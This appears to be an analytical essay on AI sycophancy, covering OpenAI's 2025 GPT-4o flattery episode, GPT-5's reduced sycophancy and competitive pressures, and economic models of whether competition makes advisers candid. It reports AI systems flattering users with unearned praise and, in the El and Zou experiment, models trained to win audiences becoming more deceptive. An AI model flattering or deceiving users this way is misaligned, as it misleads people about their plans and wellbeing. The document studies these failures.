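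OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem in enough detail. That is true, but the tests correctly measured what users chose. A larger test of the same kind would probably have given stronger evidence that users preferred HH. OpenAI's own experts were uneasy about HH, but the company followed the users' approval.

### Three days in April

Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told them they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI monitored the reaction for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

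Users preferred HH in an A/B test, but its launch drew a backlash within three days. One explanation is that test participants see only their own conversations. After the launch, people posted ChatGPT's answers online, and users could see that it praised others just as highly. Experiments suggest that people have trouble judging from within a conversation whether agreement is deserved. Comparing answers with other people makes that much easier. The people who complained may also have been unusual. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and a small group can hate a product that most people slightly prefer to the last one. OpenAI gave no usage figures for those days, so outsiders can't tell whether HH was gaining or losing users when the company withdrew it.

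OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and kept its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was not candid either, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI had removed flattery that was obvious enough to ridicule, but kept a milder form as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

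The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April after discussing it with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI and some others say it remains unclear how far AI causes such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. Case reports can't settle that question, but they gave OpenAI a reason to fear agreeableness, which its measures of user approval had never done.

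### A less agreeable model and a protest

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company rated the model's answers for sycophancy and used the rating as one of the scores in training, so sycophantic answers lost points. This directly counters a training process that favours agreement. On test questions that could elicit sycophancy, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

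So a provider can substantially reduce sycophancy when it chooses to, but it is less clear how much the provider loses by doing so. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction" and mentions "other measurable gains" in GPT-5. But OpenAI did not publish how often users came back to each model in those A/B tests. That would have been the most direct evidence of what a provider loses by making its assistant less sycophantic.

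The public response to GPT-5 was hostile. Its answers were shorter and sounded colder, and OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning. Just over 24 hours later, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Only paying subscribers got it back. Altman later said that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

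The protest is weaker evidence that users want agreement than it first appears. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some users had lost a model they had organised their work around, and suspected that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper models. Others had lost something closer to a friend. One wrote, in a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that they missed its warmth. Few people complain that an assistant has stopped agreeing with their mistakes. Some users may well have missed that agreement and experienced its absence as a loss of warmth, but we can't tell from the protest how many did.

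OpenAI then separated warmth from flattery to some extent. It made GPT-5 friendlier by having it use more phrases such as "good question" and "great start", and reported that flattery had not increased in its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. This should have helped if users had missed only warmth. But "great start" is only a matter of tone when the start is great. If GPT-5 said it to the houseplant entrepreneur about a box that loses $3, it would be making a wrong judgement.

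### Code orange and code red

In October 2025, OpenAI's managers thought the friendlier GPT-5 had not solved the problem. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

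Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* explains that OpenAI ranks urgent problems as yellow, orange or red. The company declared a code orange twice in one year, first in the spring because its assistant was sycophantic, and later because a less agreeable one was not attracting people fast enough.

The second alarm may have had little to do with candour. The most visible threat came from Google, whose Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store after Google released a popular image generator. As far as the reporting shows, nobody switched to Gemini because it flattered them. But a company losing ground to a rival's image generator can still try to regain it by making its assistant more likeable, since tone is quicker to change than ability.

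OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Altman then announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again, with a choice of personalities. This policy combined more protection for people in crisis with a more likeable assistant for everyone else. It could considerably reduce the worst harms without making ordinary advice more candid, because an assistant that responds well to a suicidal user may still praise a hopeless business plan.

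In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, above all through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). These signals included the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman also said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena.

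This memo is the clearest documented link between competition and training for approval. After a rival took the lead in a ranking based on people's preferences, OpenAI's chief executive asked for more training on such preferences. He apparently believed that the company had fixed the method's worst problems and could now get its benefits. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which allowed it to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

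The code red also had effects unrelated to flattery. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, and he delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant, and agents for shopping and health, according to Newsday. For a few weeks, the delay to advertising eased one of the pressures to keep users talking. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models found no sign of a large rise in sycophancy afterwards, although it did not isolate the effect of Altman's memo.

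### How many people still wanted GPT-4o?

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered what people liked about it, along with options to adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. Free users, the great majority, had been unable to choose the model since August. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If about one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, 0.1% of all users was about 1.2% of paying users, and a somewhat higher share of those whose plans included the model. The figure also left out anyone who used GPT-4o on other days but not on the day of the count.

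Even a corrected figure would probably be small, but it would count only people devoted enough to GPT-4o to pay for it and keep looking for it in a menu, which takes much more than a preference. Most of the people who picked the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment would presumably never have opened a submenu to get it back. The petitions against the decision are also a poor measure of general demand. More than 20,000 people signed them, about 0.0025% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

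Low use was only part of the reason for the retirement. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives, according to the Journal article in To Vima. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Lawyers for the plaintiffs claimed credit for the retirement. Their claim is self-interested but plausible, because a company can easily give up a model that has few users and many lawsuits.

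OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o from everyone at once. Its announcement left developers' access unchanged, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business customers until 3 April to stop using the model in their customised assistants. This fits a concern about people who had become attached to GPT-4o in long personal conversations, which was a small risk for a company using it to sort invoices.

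### New launch rules and an old measure

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts who tried a model by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. If behavioural problems had been grounds for stopping a launch in April, the Model Behavior team's objection could have kept HH from being released.

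The rule still leaves managers to decide how serious an objection must be. GPT-5 shows that OpenAI did begin to measure sycophancy and train against it. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI declining to release a model that users liked but experts considered too agreeable, though cancelled launches seldom become public. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The reported disagreement was about quality in general, so OpenAI may not have broken its rule on behaviour. The decision does show that staff who asked for more time were in a weak position while the company was trying to catch up with Google.

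OpenAI changed its measures of success less than its launch rules, though it did promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for. It would still track whether they returned "daily, weekly, or monthly", because it said returning showed that ChatGPT was useful, but users had also been more likely to return daily when using HH.

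OpenAI had some evidence of its own that heavy use doesn't always mean that a product is good for its users. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the product daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, yet a company that measures success by daily visits will count them among its greatest successes. The finding doesn't prove that use does harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

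By late 2026, OpenAI's main concern had shifted from users to revenue. After Anthropic overtook it in revenue, Altman attributed OpenAI's slide to mistakes in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and did not blame a lack of warmth, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). That December, Brockman put near-term revenue ahead of weekly users, which made the kind of metric that had helped HH less important. But OpenAI has still been measuring approval for much longer than it has been measuring sycophancy.

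### An experiment on winning an audience

OpenAI changed many things at once, so its history can't isolate what training on people's choices does to a model, but a controlled experiment can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available language models to win over audiences, then checked how often the models had become deceptive.

El and Zou had models write a sales pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description, a campaign statement for a real candidate from a biography, or a social media post about a news article. For each item, the model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned to produce more messages like the one the majority chose. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to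 predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task. They had GPT-4o look for claims that misrepresented the product in sales pitches, and for disinformation in the other two tasks. These are the results for text feedback, where 50% would mean that the audience liked both versions equally:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
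|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful and nobody had rewarded them for lying. In one case, a model trained on customers' choices wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that the model had added this detail.

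The increases are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the larger gain in sales raised deception by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. No one actually bought anything, and the "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. Some of the large percentages also reflect only a few messages. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, while its success with customers hardly changed.

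The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. The gains in persuasiveness seem more reliable. In a separate check, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers.

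Advising a user is different from trying to win an audience. If the houseplant entrepreneur asks a model to write an advertisement, her customers judge the result, and a false claim can help her while harming them. If she asks whether the business will succeed, she judges the answer herself and will bear the loss if it is wrong. She has a reason to want the truth and, unlike the simulated customers, she can check the answer against her own accounts. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may punish fabricated claims that a simulated audience can't detect.

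But unlike the writer of an advertisement, an AI assistant can learn from the conversation what a user hopes to hear and fit its answer to her. El and Zou did not measure that kind of agreeableness. Their experiment supports the more general point that if people choose between answers without knowing which is true, training a model on their choices can make it less truthful, even when nobody prefers falsehood. This also applies to OpenAI's training on users' choices.

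Nor did El and Zou vary the amount of competition. The training messages came from one model, and no rival adapted to its success.

### Competition, growth targets and legal risk

GPT-4o's sycophancy, too, is better explained by training for approval than by competition. If competition had pushed ChatGPT toward agreeableness, sycophancy should have increased as competition did, but what happened was closer to the opposite. OpenAI released the most notoriously sycophantic version in April 2025, when ChatGPT had far more users than other assistants. By October, when Turley wrote of unprecedented competitive pressure, the default model was much less sycophantic. OpenAI did face some competition before April, however. DT Next's *High-wire act* dates the loss of its head start to the 18 months before mid-2026, so rivals were already catching up in early 2025, and OpenAI had always watched its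 position on LM Arena. Still, no account of the April launch describes HH as a response to a competitor.

A growth target is enough to explain that launch. OpenAI wanted more people to return each day, so it tested several versions and released the one they came back to. It would have had reason to do this even without rivals, because its investors expected growth and it needed revenue to pay for its computing contracts, which came to as much as $1.4 trillion by the end of 2025.

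Competition is a more plausible explanation for the events of October and December. Turley and Altman both referred to it when they asked for a more popular product. A monopolist could have waited for users to get used to a colder assistant, but OpenAI's users could switch to Gemini. Even under that pressure, OpenAI did not make GPT-4o the default again. It restored the old model for a small group of subscribers and tried to make the new one friendlier. Competition seems to have limited how cold OpenAI was willing to let ChatGPT become, but there is little evidence that it undid the reduction in sycophancy.

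Public reaction quickly corrected OpenAI in April, but in August the public pushed in the other direction and OpenAI gave way just as fast. Both protests came from the users who cared most, who did not represent users in general. People could easily mock praise for a soggy cereal cafe, but they are much less likely to protest against a slightly too hopeful opinion of a plausible business plan, because each user sees only the opinion she receives and has no reason to doubt it.

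Lawsuits can't explain the withdrawal of HH or most of the work on GPT-5, since the Raine family did not sue until August and OpenAI launched GPT-5 early that month. They more plausibly influenced the later protections for people in distress and the retirement of GPT-4o, though OpenAI also had ethical reasons and a reputation to protect. Legal risk gives a provider a strong reason to prevent deaths and psychotic episodes but less reason to stop encouraging bad plans, because a user who loses her savings on a houseplant business will have trouble proving that an assistant's encouragement was to blame.

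Web visits to ChatGPT held roughly steady while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, so a less sycophantic default did not drive users away in large numbers. The change may have lost OpenAI some of the growth that its rivals saw, or Google and Anthropic may have won those users with better images and code.

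## When does economic theory say that competition makes advisers more honest?

Unlike OpenAI's record, economic models can isolate the effect of competition. Economists assume self-interested advisers, specify what users can find out, and work out which answers serve the advisers best. Several models give encouraging results, but these depend on assumptions that AI advice only partly meets.

### What a flattering answer costs

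Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattering a user earns a provider 1 unit of profit per answer, because she enjoys the answer and comes back. If she discovers the flattery, she leaves, and the provider loses 20 units of future profit. Candour is then more profitable only if the probability of discovery is above 5%. At 2%, a provider that flatters 100 users gains 100 units and loses, on average, 40 units when two of them leave.

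A rival changes both the gain and the loss. Without a rival, a user who leaves in annoyance has to manage without an assistant and may soon return. With one, she can leave for good, which costs the provider more. But flattery also earns more, because a pleasing answer can now win users from the rival as well as keep existing ones. The threshold is the gain divided by the loss, and it can move either way:

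| | Gain from flattery | Loss on discovery | Candour pays if discovery is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Rival mainly raises the loss | 1.5 | 60 | 2.5% |
| Rival mainly raises the gain | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |

Competition therefore favours candour only if it raises the loss by a larger factor than the gain. It could also make discovery more likely, since a rival's answer may show the user that her usual assistant flattered her.

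The example omits the risk that users will also leave a candid provider because they wrongly conclude that its unwelcome answers are mistakes. If a candid answer has a 3% chance of driving the user away, a provider with no rival profits more from candour only when flattery has at least an 8% chance of being discovered. If candid answers drive away as many users as flattering ones do, candour is never more profitable.

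### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that this danger arises even when people aren't vain and want only the truth. They modelled a news firm that is either excellent and always right, or ordinary and usually right. Readers don't know which. An excellent firm always reports what it knows, but an ordinary firm can misreport, and its only aim is to make readers think it is excellent.

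The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose the houseplant entrepreneur is 70% sure that her plan is sound. She then expects a 70% chance of praise from an excellent assistant. An ordinary assistant is right 80% of the time, and if it reports honestly, she expects only a 62% chance of praise from it. The figure is lower because she thinks her plan is probably sound, so a mistake is more likely to be undeserved criticism than undeserved praise. Praise is therefore slight evidence that the assistant is excellent. If she initially thought it equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, praise raises the chance that it is excellent to 53%, and criticism lowers it to 44%.

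This is rational. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper has probably made a mistake.

An ordinary assistant that wants a reputation for accuracy now has a reason to slant its answers. If the user never learns the truth, it will praise the plan as often as she expects an excellent assistant to. If it praised less often, praise would still improve its reputation, so it would gain by praising more. If it praised more often, criticism would improve its reputation instead. To raise its rate of praise from 62% to 70%, it has to turn about 21% of its unfavourable findings into praise.

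The entrepreneur would hardly notice the slant, because by her own estimate it lowers the assistant's accuracy only from 80% to 78%. But if her plan is unsound, which is when she most needs a warning, the slant lowers her chance of getting one from 80% to 63%.

Readers in this model don't enjoy flattery, and slanting can leave everyone worse off. When excellent firms are rare, an ordinary firm would profit from a rule that forced it to be honest, because readers would pay more for its reports. Promising honesty wouldn't be enough, because readers would still judge the firm by whether its reports sounded right. The model therefore supports one explanation of the experiments on what users prefer, which is that people may favour an assistant that agrees with them because they value accuracy.

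If readers are likely enough to learn the truth later, a firm does best by reporting whatever it thinks is most likely to be true, because a report that turns out false shows that the firm is ordinary. In the example above, suppose that the provider's future income is proportional to its reputation and that it began with the same 70% confidence in the plan as the user. The provider is then fully honest if the user has at least about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Below that threshold, it slants its advice less as the chance rises.

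Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts, which readers can check the next day, and more in reports on a foreign war. AI advice also varies in how easily users can check it. A programmer can run an assistant's code within a minute, and an accountant can check its total against the books. The entrepreneur might wait a year to learn whether her plan works, and if she heeds a warning, she never learns whether it was right. In the model, however, a correct warning is as likely to be confirmed as correct praise. In practice, a candid provider might lose reputation for an unwelcome answer and never get credit for being right.

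*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an entry in the AEA's public register of economic experiments, describes a planned direct test of the role of feedback. In the design, American adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions, see an AI system's response to 30 of them and rate each response with up to five stars. Some participants are asked about English usage and mathematics, others about political and social matters that people often get wrong. The researchers also vary when participants learn the correct answers. If the theory is right, participants who know the correct answers before rating should give less weight to whether the AI agreed with them.

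### What a second opinion can correct

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition makes firms more honest because rivals can expose a slanted story. One firm reports a story first. Its rivals then learn the truth and publish their own reports. The more rivals there are, the more likely a reader is to see one of these reports and discover any slant in the first. With enough rivals, the first firm stops slanting its story.

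The rivals must be independent. If one company owns all the firms, and they are all excellent or all ordinary, they confirm each other's reports, and adding more of them changes nothing. This could be a problem for AI assistants even without common ownership. Many products run on the same few models, so a user who checks one against another may hear the same mistake twice. Even separately built models may share a tendency to agree with the user if their providers trained them on similar ratings.

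A greater difficulty is that the rivals in the model know the truth for certain. A second assistant usually sees the same business plan as the first and is no better able to tell whether customers will come. Suppose the entrepreneur asks two assistants, each of which she believes is right 80% of the time, and one praises the plan while the other criticises it. The two opinions cancel out, so she is still 70% sure that the plan is sound. She must also conclude that the assistant that praised it is probably right, so if she has no way to check, the second opinion lowers the candid assistant's reputation.

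This is the usual problem with credence goods. If one mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are worn and another tells her they are fine, she knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. Competition gives buyers more opinions, but doesn't by itself help them judge which is right. A second opinion helps more when it comes with something they can verify. If the critical assistant points out that each box costs $33 and sells for $30, the user can do the subtraction herself. Competition should therefore do more for candour about arithmetic than for candour about, say, the quality of a novel.

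She also has to ask for the second opinion. Many people already use more than one assistant, but that doesn't mean they ask each one the same question.

Assistants also lack a safeguard that some newspapers have. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a firm with equal numbers of readers on each side of a question reports honestly, because a slant that pleases one half of its audience displeases the other half just as much. (If readers with opposing beliefs choose different firms, each firm may slant toward its own readers.) A newspaper prints the same story for everybody, but an assistant answers each user in private, so it can tell both sides of a quarrel that they are right, and neither is likely to see what it told the other. The flattering GPT-4o update partly lost this privacy when people posted its answers online.

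### Picking one of two answers

Preference training relies on people choosing between two answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses this kind of choice. In their model, a judge hears from an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, and tries to pick the expert. Both speakers want to be picked, and the judge has only a rough idea of the truth herself.

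Suppose the question is how much the houseplant business will make or lose each month, and every result between a loss of $1,000 and a profit of $1,000 is equally likely. The judge's own estimate can be wrong by up to $500 in either direction, so she can reject any answer more than $500 away from it. If both answers are within $500 of her estimate, she has no further evidence about which speaker is the expert.

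The quack's behaviour depends on what she does in that case. If she tosses a coin, a guess of $0 passes her test half the time, while a guess at either end of the range passes only a quarter of the time. The quack will therefore always guess $0. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering and interpret it as a form of sycophancy, since the quack gives the answer the judge is most likely to accept.

The judge can remove this temptation by favouring the more extreme of two plausible answers. In this example, she must pick a surviving guess from either end of the range 83% of the time and a surviving guess of $0 only 42% of the time. Every guess then gives the quack the same 21% chance of winning, so he gains nothing by pandering. The expert has no reason to misreport either, because a false report is more likely to fail the judge's test. She finds the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove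 that no other procedure, including a longer debate between the speakers, would find him more often.

They apply the result to post-training, the later stage of an AI system's development, which includes preference training. If raters behave like this judge, having them choose between two answers is enough to keep a well-informed system truthful, and a system invents answers only when it lacks the information and is guessing. This suggests that training on people's choices need not produce flattery. In this model, the harm comes from how people choose when they can't tell which answer is better.

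Real raters have no incentive to favour the surprising answer. When both answers look plausible, the judge loses nothing by tossing a coin, so the model shows only that she could favour the surprising answer, not that she would. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that human raters reward answers that match their beliefs, which is worse than tossing a coin. A provider might try to correct for this by telling raters to choose the answer they least expected when in doubt, but that rule could also reward extravagant praise, because a surprising answer can be a welcome one. For example, a forecast of a $1,000 profit is just as extreme as a forecast of a $1,000 loss.

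In the model, the more trusted speaker panders less as the two speakers' reputations become more equal. Suppose the judge starts out 80% confident that the well-known speaker is the expert. If that speaker is in fact the quack, he will keep his guesses between a loss of $250 and a profit of $250, while an unknown quack would still guess across the whole range. A speaker whom people already trust can win by avoiding implausible claims. If this carries over to assistants, competition between equally respected providers should produce less pandering than a market in which everyone trusts the leader.

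The model depends most on the assumption that the judge cares only about finding the better-informed speaker. That may be true of a programmer comparing two pieces of code, but many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose a sycophantic assistant because they felt understood. The model also assumes that one speaker knows much more than the other, whereas the two answers in preference training often come from the same language model. If neither answer reflects better information, choosing between them can't reward knowledge, and tone and agreement are likely to matter more.

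### Advisers with opposing interests

The advisers discussed so far wanted a good reputation or a judge's vote, but an adviser may also care about what the user does next. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, show how little a user may gain from such an adviser when it has no rival, even if it knows everything. Suppose 30% of business plans are sound, and an assistant knows which ones but gains whenever a user goes ahead. It can recommend all the sound plans and three sevenths of the unsound ones. Half of the plans it recommends are then sound, which is just enough to make following the recommendation reasonable. Users who follow it make the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if they had rejected every plan without asking.

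Yachbes and Tardos prove that the same holds for any number of yes-or-no questions when the answers are unrelated. If the answers are related, the user can make more correct decisions than she would alone, but at most 50% more.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give conditions under which several self-interested advisers serve a user almost as well as one whose interests are identical to hers. The main condition is that the advisers' biases cancel out, so that some weighted average of their interests matches the user's, apart from a constant, even if no single adviser is trustworthy.

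Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are two drugs and two companies. Each company cares about the patient but also gains 4 units if the doctor prescribes its own drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of A | 10 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of B | 6 | 12 |
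| Average of the two makers | 8 | 10 |

The maker of A would recommend the worse drug. But the two companies' values always average the patient's benefit plus 2, so the condition holds exactly.

To prove this, suppose the doctor ends up with bad advice in equilibrium. Either company could switch to giving her the best possible advice, and she would follow it. In equilibrium neither company gains by switching, so their average payoff wouldn't rise if she had the best advice. But that average matches the patient's interest, and the patient would be better off, which is a contradiction. If the average matches the user's interest only approximately, the user loses at most twice the mismatch.

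The condition fails if both advisers gain from the same thing. Suppose the doctor already favours drug A, and each provider gains 4 units when she does what she already favours. Both providers now value drug A at 10 and drug B at 8, so any weighted average of their values is also higher for drug A, although drug B is better for the patient. Both assistants can endorse drug A. Neither provider gains if its assistant says that drug B is better, because the doctor would then prescribe drug B, which both providers value less. Adding a third provider with the same interest in agreement would not change this.

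The guarantee for imperfect matches doesn't rule out prescribing the wrong drug here. The closest match still differs from the patient's interest by 2 units, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 4, and the wrong drug leaves the patient only 2 units worse off. More generally, when every provider gains the same amount from agreement, the theorem rules out only mistakes that harm the user by more than that amount.

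Evidence can partly settle whether the condition holds for real assistants. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one set of instructions, to represent the user, and under 100 reworded versions, to represent imperfect AI systems. The best weighted average of the 100 versions matched the user's ratings with about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71%. They also simulated small markets with up to six providers, and in most of them a second provider helped the user considerably.

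These tests are encouraging about biases that differ from system to system, since rewording an instruction produces errors in many directions and some of them cancel. But sycophancy pushes every system toward the user. Among replies that gave a clear verdict, those from every model Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the person asking for advice far more often than human replies did, so any weighted average of those models would too. One would expect this pattern if providers gained from the same thing, but it doesn't directly test the condition, which concerns providers' aims rather than their models' replies. Human replies also aren't always right.

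The model is too pessimistic about AI assistants because its providers care about what the user does but, unlike a company that sells subscriptions, gain nothing from being chosen. Suppose the doctor subscribes to one of the two assistants, and a subscription is worth 5 units to its provider. If both endorse drug A, each wins her subscription half the time and expects 12.5 units. A provider that candidly recommended drug B would certainly win it and get 13. With these numbers, a provider does better by being candid whenever a subscription is worth more than 4 units, even though both providers gain from agreement.

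But this works only if she can tell which assistant would serve her better. Collina and colleagues assume that she works out how useful each adviser would be before she chooses, and they describe their analysis as highly stylised. A company that tests several assistants on its own past invoices comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but someone who wants advice about a quarrel doesn't. If she mistakes agreement for accuracy, the competition for her subscription rewards agreement.

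Opposing interests may also fail to help if advisers face little penalty for misleading. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies a person deciding between two actions. One source wants her to go ahead, a second wants her to refuse, and both know the facts. Either source can misreport the facts, but larger distortions bring larger penalties, such as reputational damage or legal risk. Adding the second source limits how far the first can mislead her, but also introduces new distortions. The second source reliably helps her when its own penalties for misreporting are high enough. Otherwise, if she was already very sceptical, she might have done better with the first source alone.

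Even when she makes better decisions, society as a whole may not gain, because the first source loses whatever it earned by persuading her. This is a reason to treat whether competition makes advisers honest and whether it makes everyone better off as separate questions.

AI assistants don't fit this model well. Few providers have a particular interest in talking a user out of her plans, so rival assistants usually don't oppose each other as prosecution and defence do. The risk a provider takes by misreporting also varies greatly. A false postage rate is easy to expose and could embarrass the provider, but calling a weak plan promising carries almost no risk because hardly anyone could prove that it was a distortion.

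### Users who leave after an error

The opening example assumed that a provider loses 20 units when a user leaves, but competition might eliminate that loss. If rivals cut prices to the level of their costs, a subscriber brings in no profit, so the provider has no financial reason to work carefully to keep her. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, examine this problem in a market where firms buy answers from AI models, check them if they choose to, and resell them. A hallucination is a false claim that a model presents as true. In the paper's economic model, the user sees the hallucination afterwards and ends the relationship.

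A firm that expects no future business does no checking. Otherwise, checking pays if it costs less than the customer's value times the reduction in the chance of losing her. If checking lowers the chance of a hallucination from 20% to 5%, and a customer is worth 20 units in future profit, a firm would spend up to 3 units on it. (This ignores that firms value later profit less.) Competition pushes the price down, but only to the lowest level at which checking still pays. Users accept a price above cost because they understand that a firm with no future profit to lose would stop checking.

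Firms also check more when a larger share of users have a lot at stake. In a numerical example by Iyidogan and Ozkes, ordinary users lose 1.5 units from a hallucination and high-stakes users lose 10. Once high-stakes users make up more than about a quarter of the market, firms switch to a more reliable and more expensive underlying model. This suggests that assistants for lawyers or doctors would be more accurate and more expensive than assistants for the general public.

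The result depends on the user seeing the error. That assumption is reasonable for some hallucinations, such as an invented court case that a lawyer looks up, but much less so for flattery, which users find hard to recognise. Competition could therefore penalise providers for invented facts but not for unearned praise. A provider might then become steadily more accurate in everything users can check, and sincerely advertise this, while remaining agreeable in its judgements.

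Some users also stay after they notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* includes posts from people who stopped using AI for emotional matters but kept using it for practical tasks. They might well keep paying the same subscription. If half of the users who discover flattery remain profitable customers, the average loss in the opening example falls from 20 units to 10, and candour is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

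The law might punish bad advice that users can't detect. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulated markets for credence goods in which language models played both the experts and their customers. Under a liability rule, experts had to solve the customer's problem, but they could still charge for an expensive treatment when a cheap one would do. All the simulated customers were willing to consult an expert under this rule, but the experts always overcharged for small problems unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes. They also set prices near the monopoly level of 8, rather than the 5 that theory predicts under competition.

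Liability thus ensured only the part of the service that the rule covered, and sellers decided the rest. It might likewise discourage AI providers from offering assistants that make up regulations, but not assistants that are too enthusiastic about a business plan.

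## Does theory predict one kind of assistant or several?

Even when most users want agreement, providers that all supply it have to share those users, so one of them may earn more by serving the minority who want criticism. Whether it does depends largely on how many providers there are and how much each group of users is worth to them.

### Seventy who want agreement, thirty who want criticism

In an invented market, much simpler than the real one, 70 of every 100 users want an assistant that agrees with them and 30 want one that criticises them. Each provider offers either an agreeable assistant or a candid one. Users choose the kind they want, or use the only kind available, and providers of the same kind split their users equally.

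| Providers | Users each, if all are agreeable | Users of a lone candid provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 30 | All agreeable |
| 3 | 33 | 30 | All agreeable |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | One turns candid |

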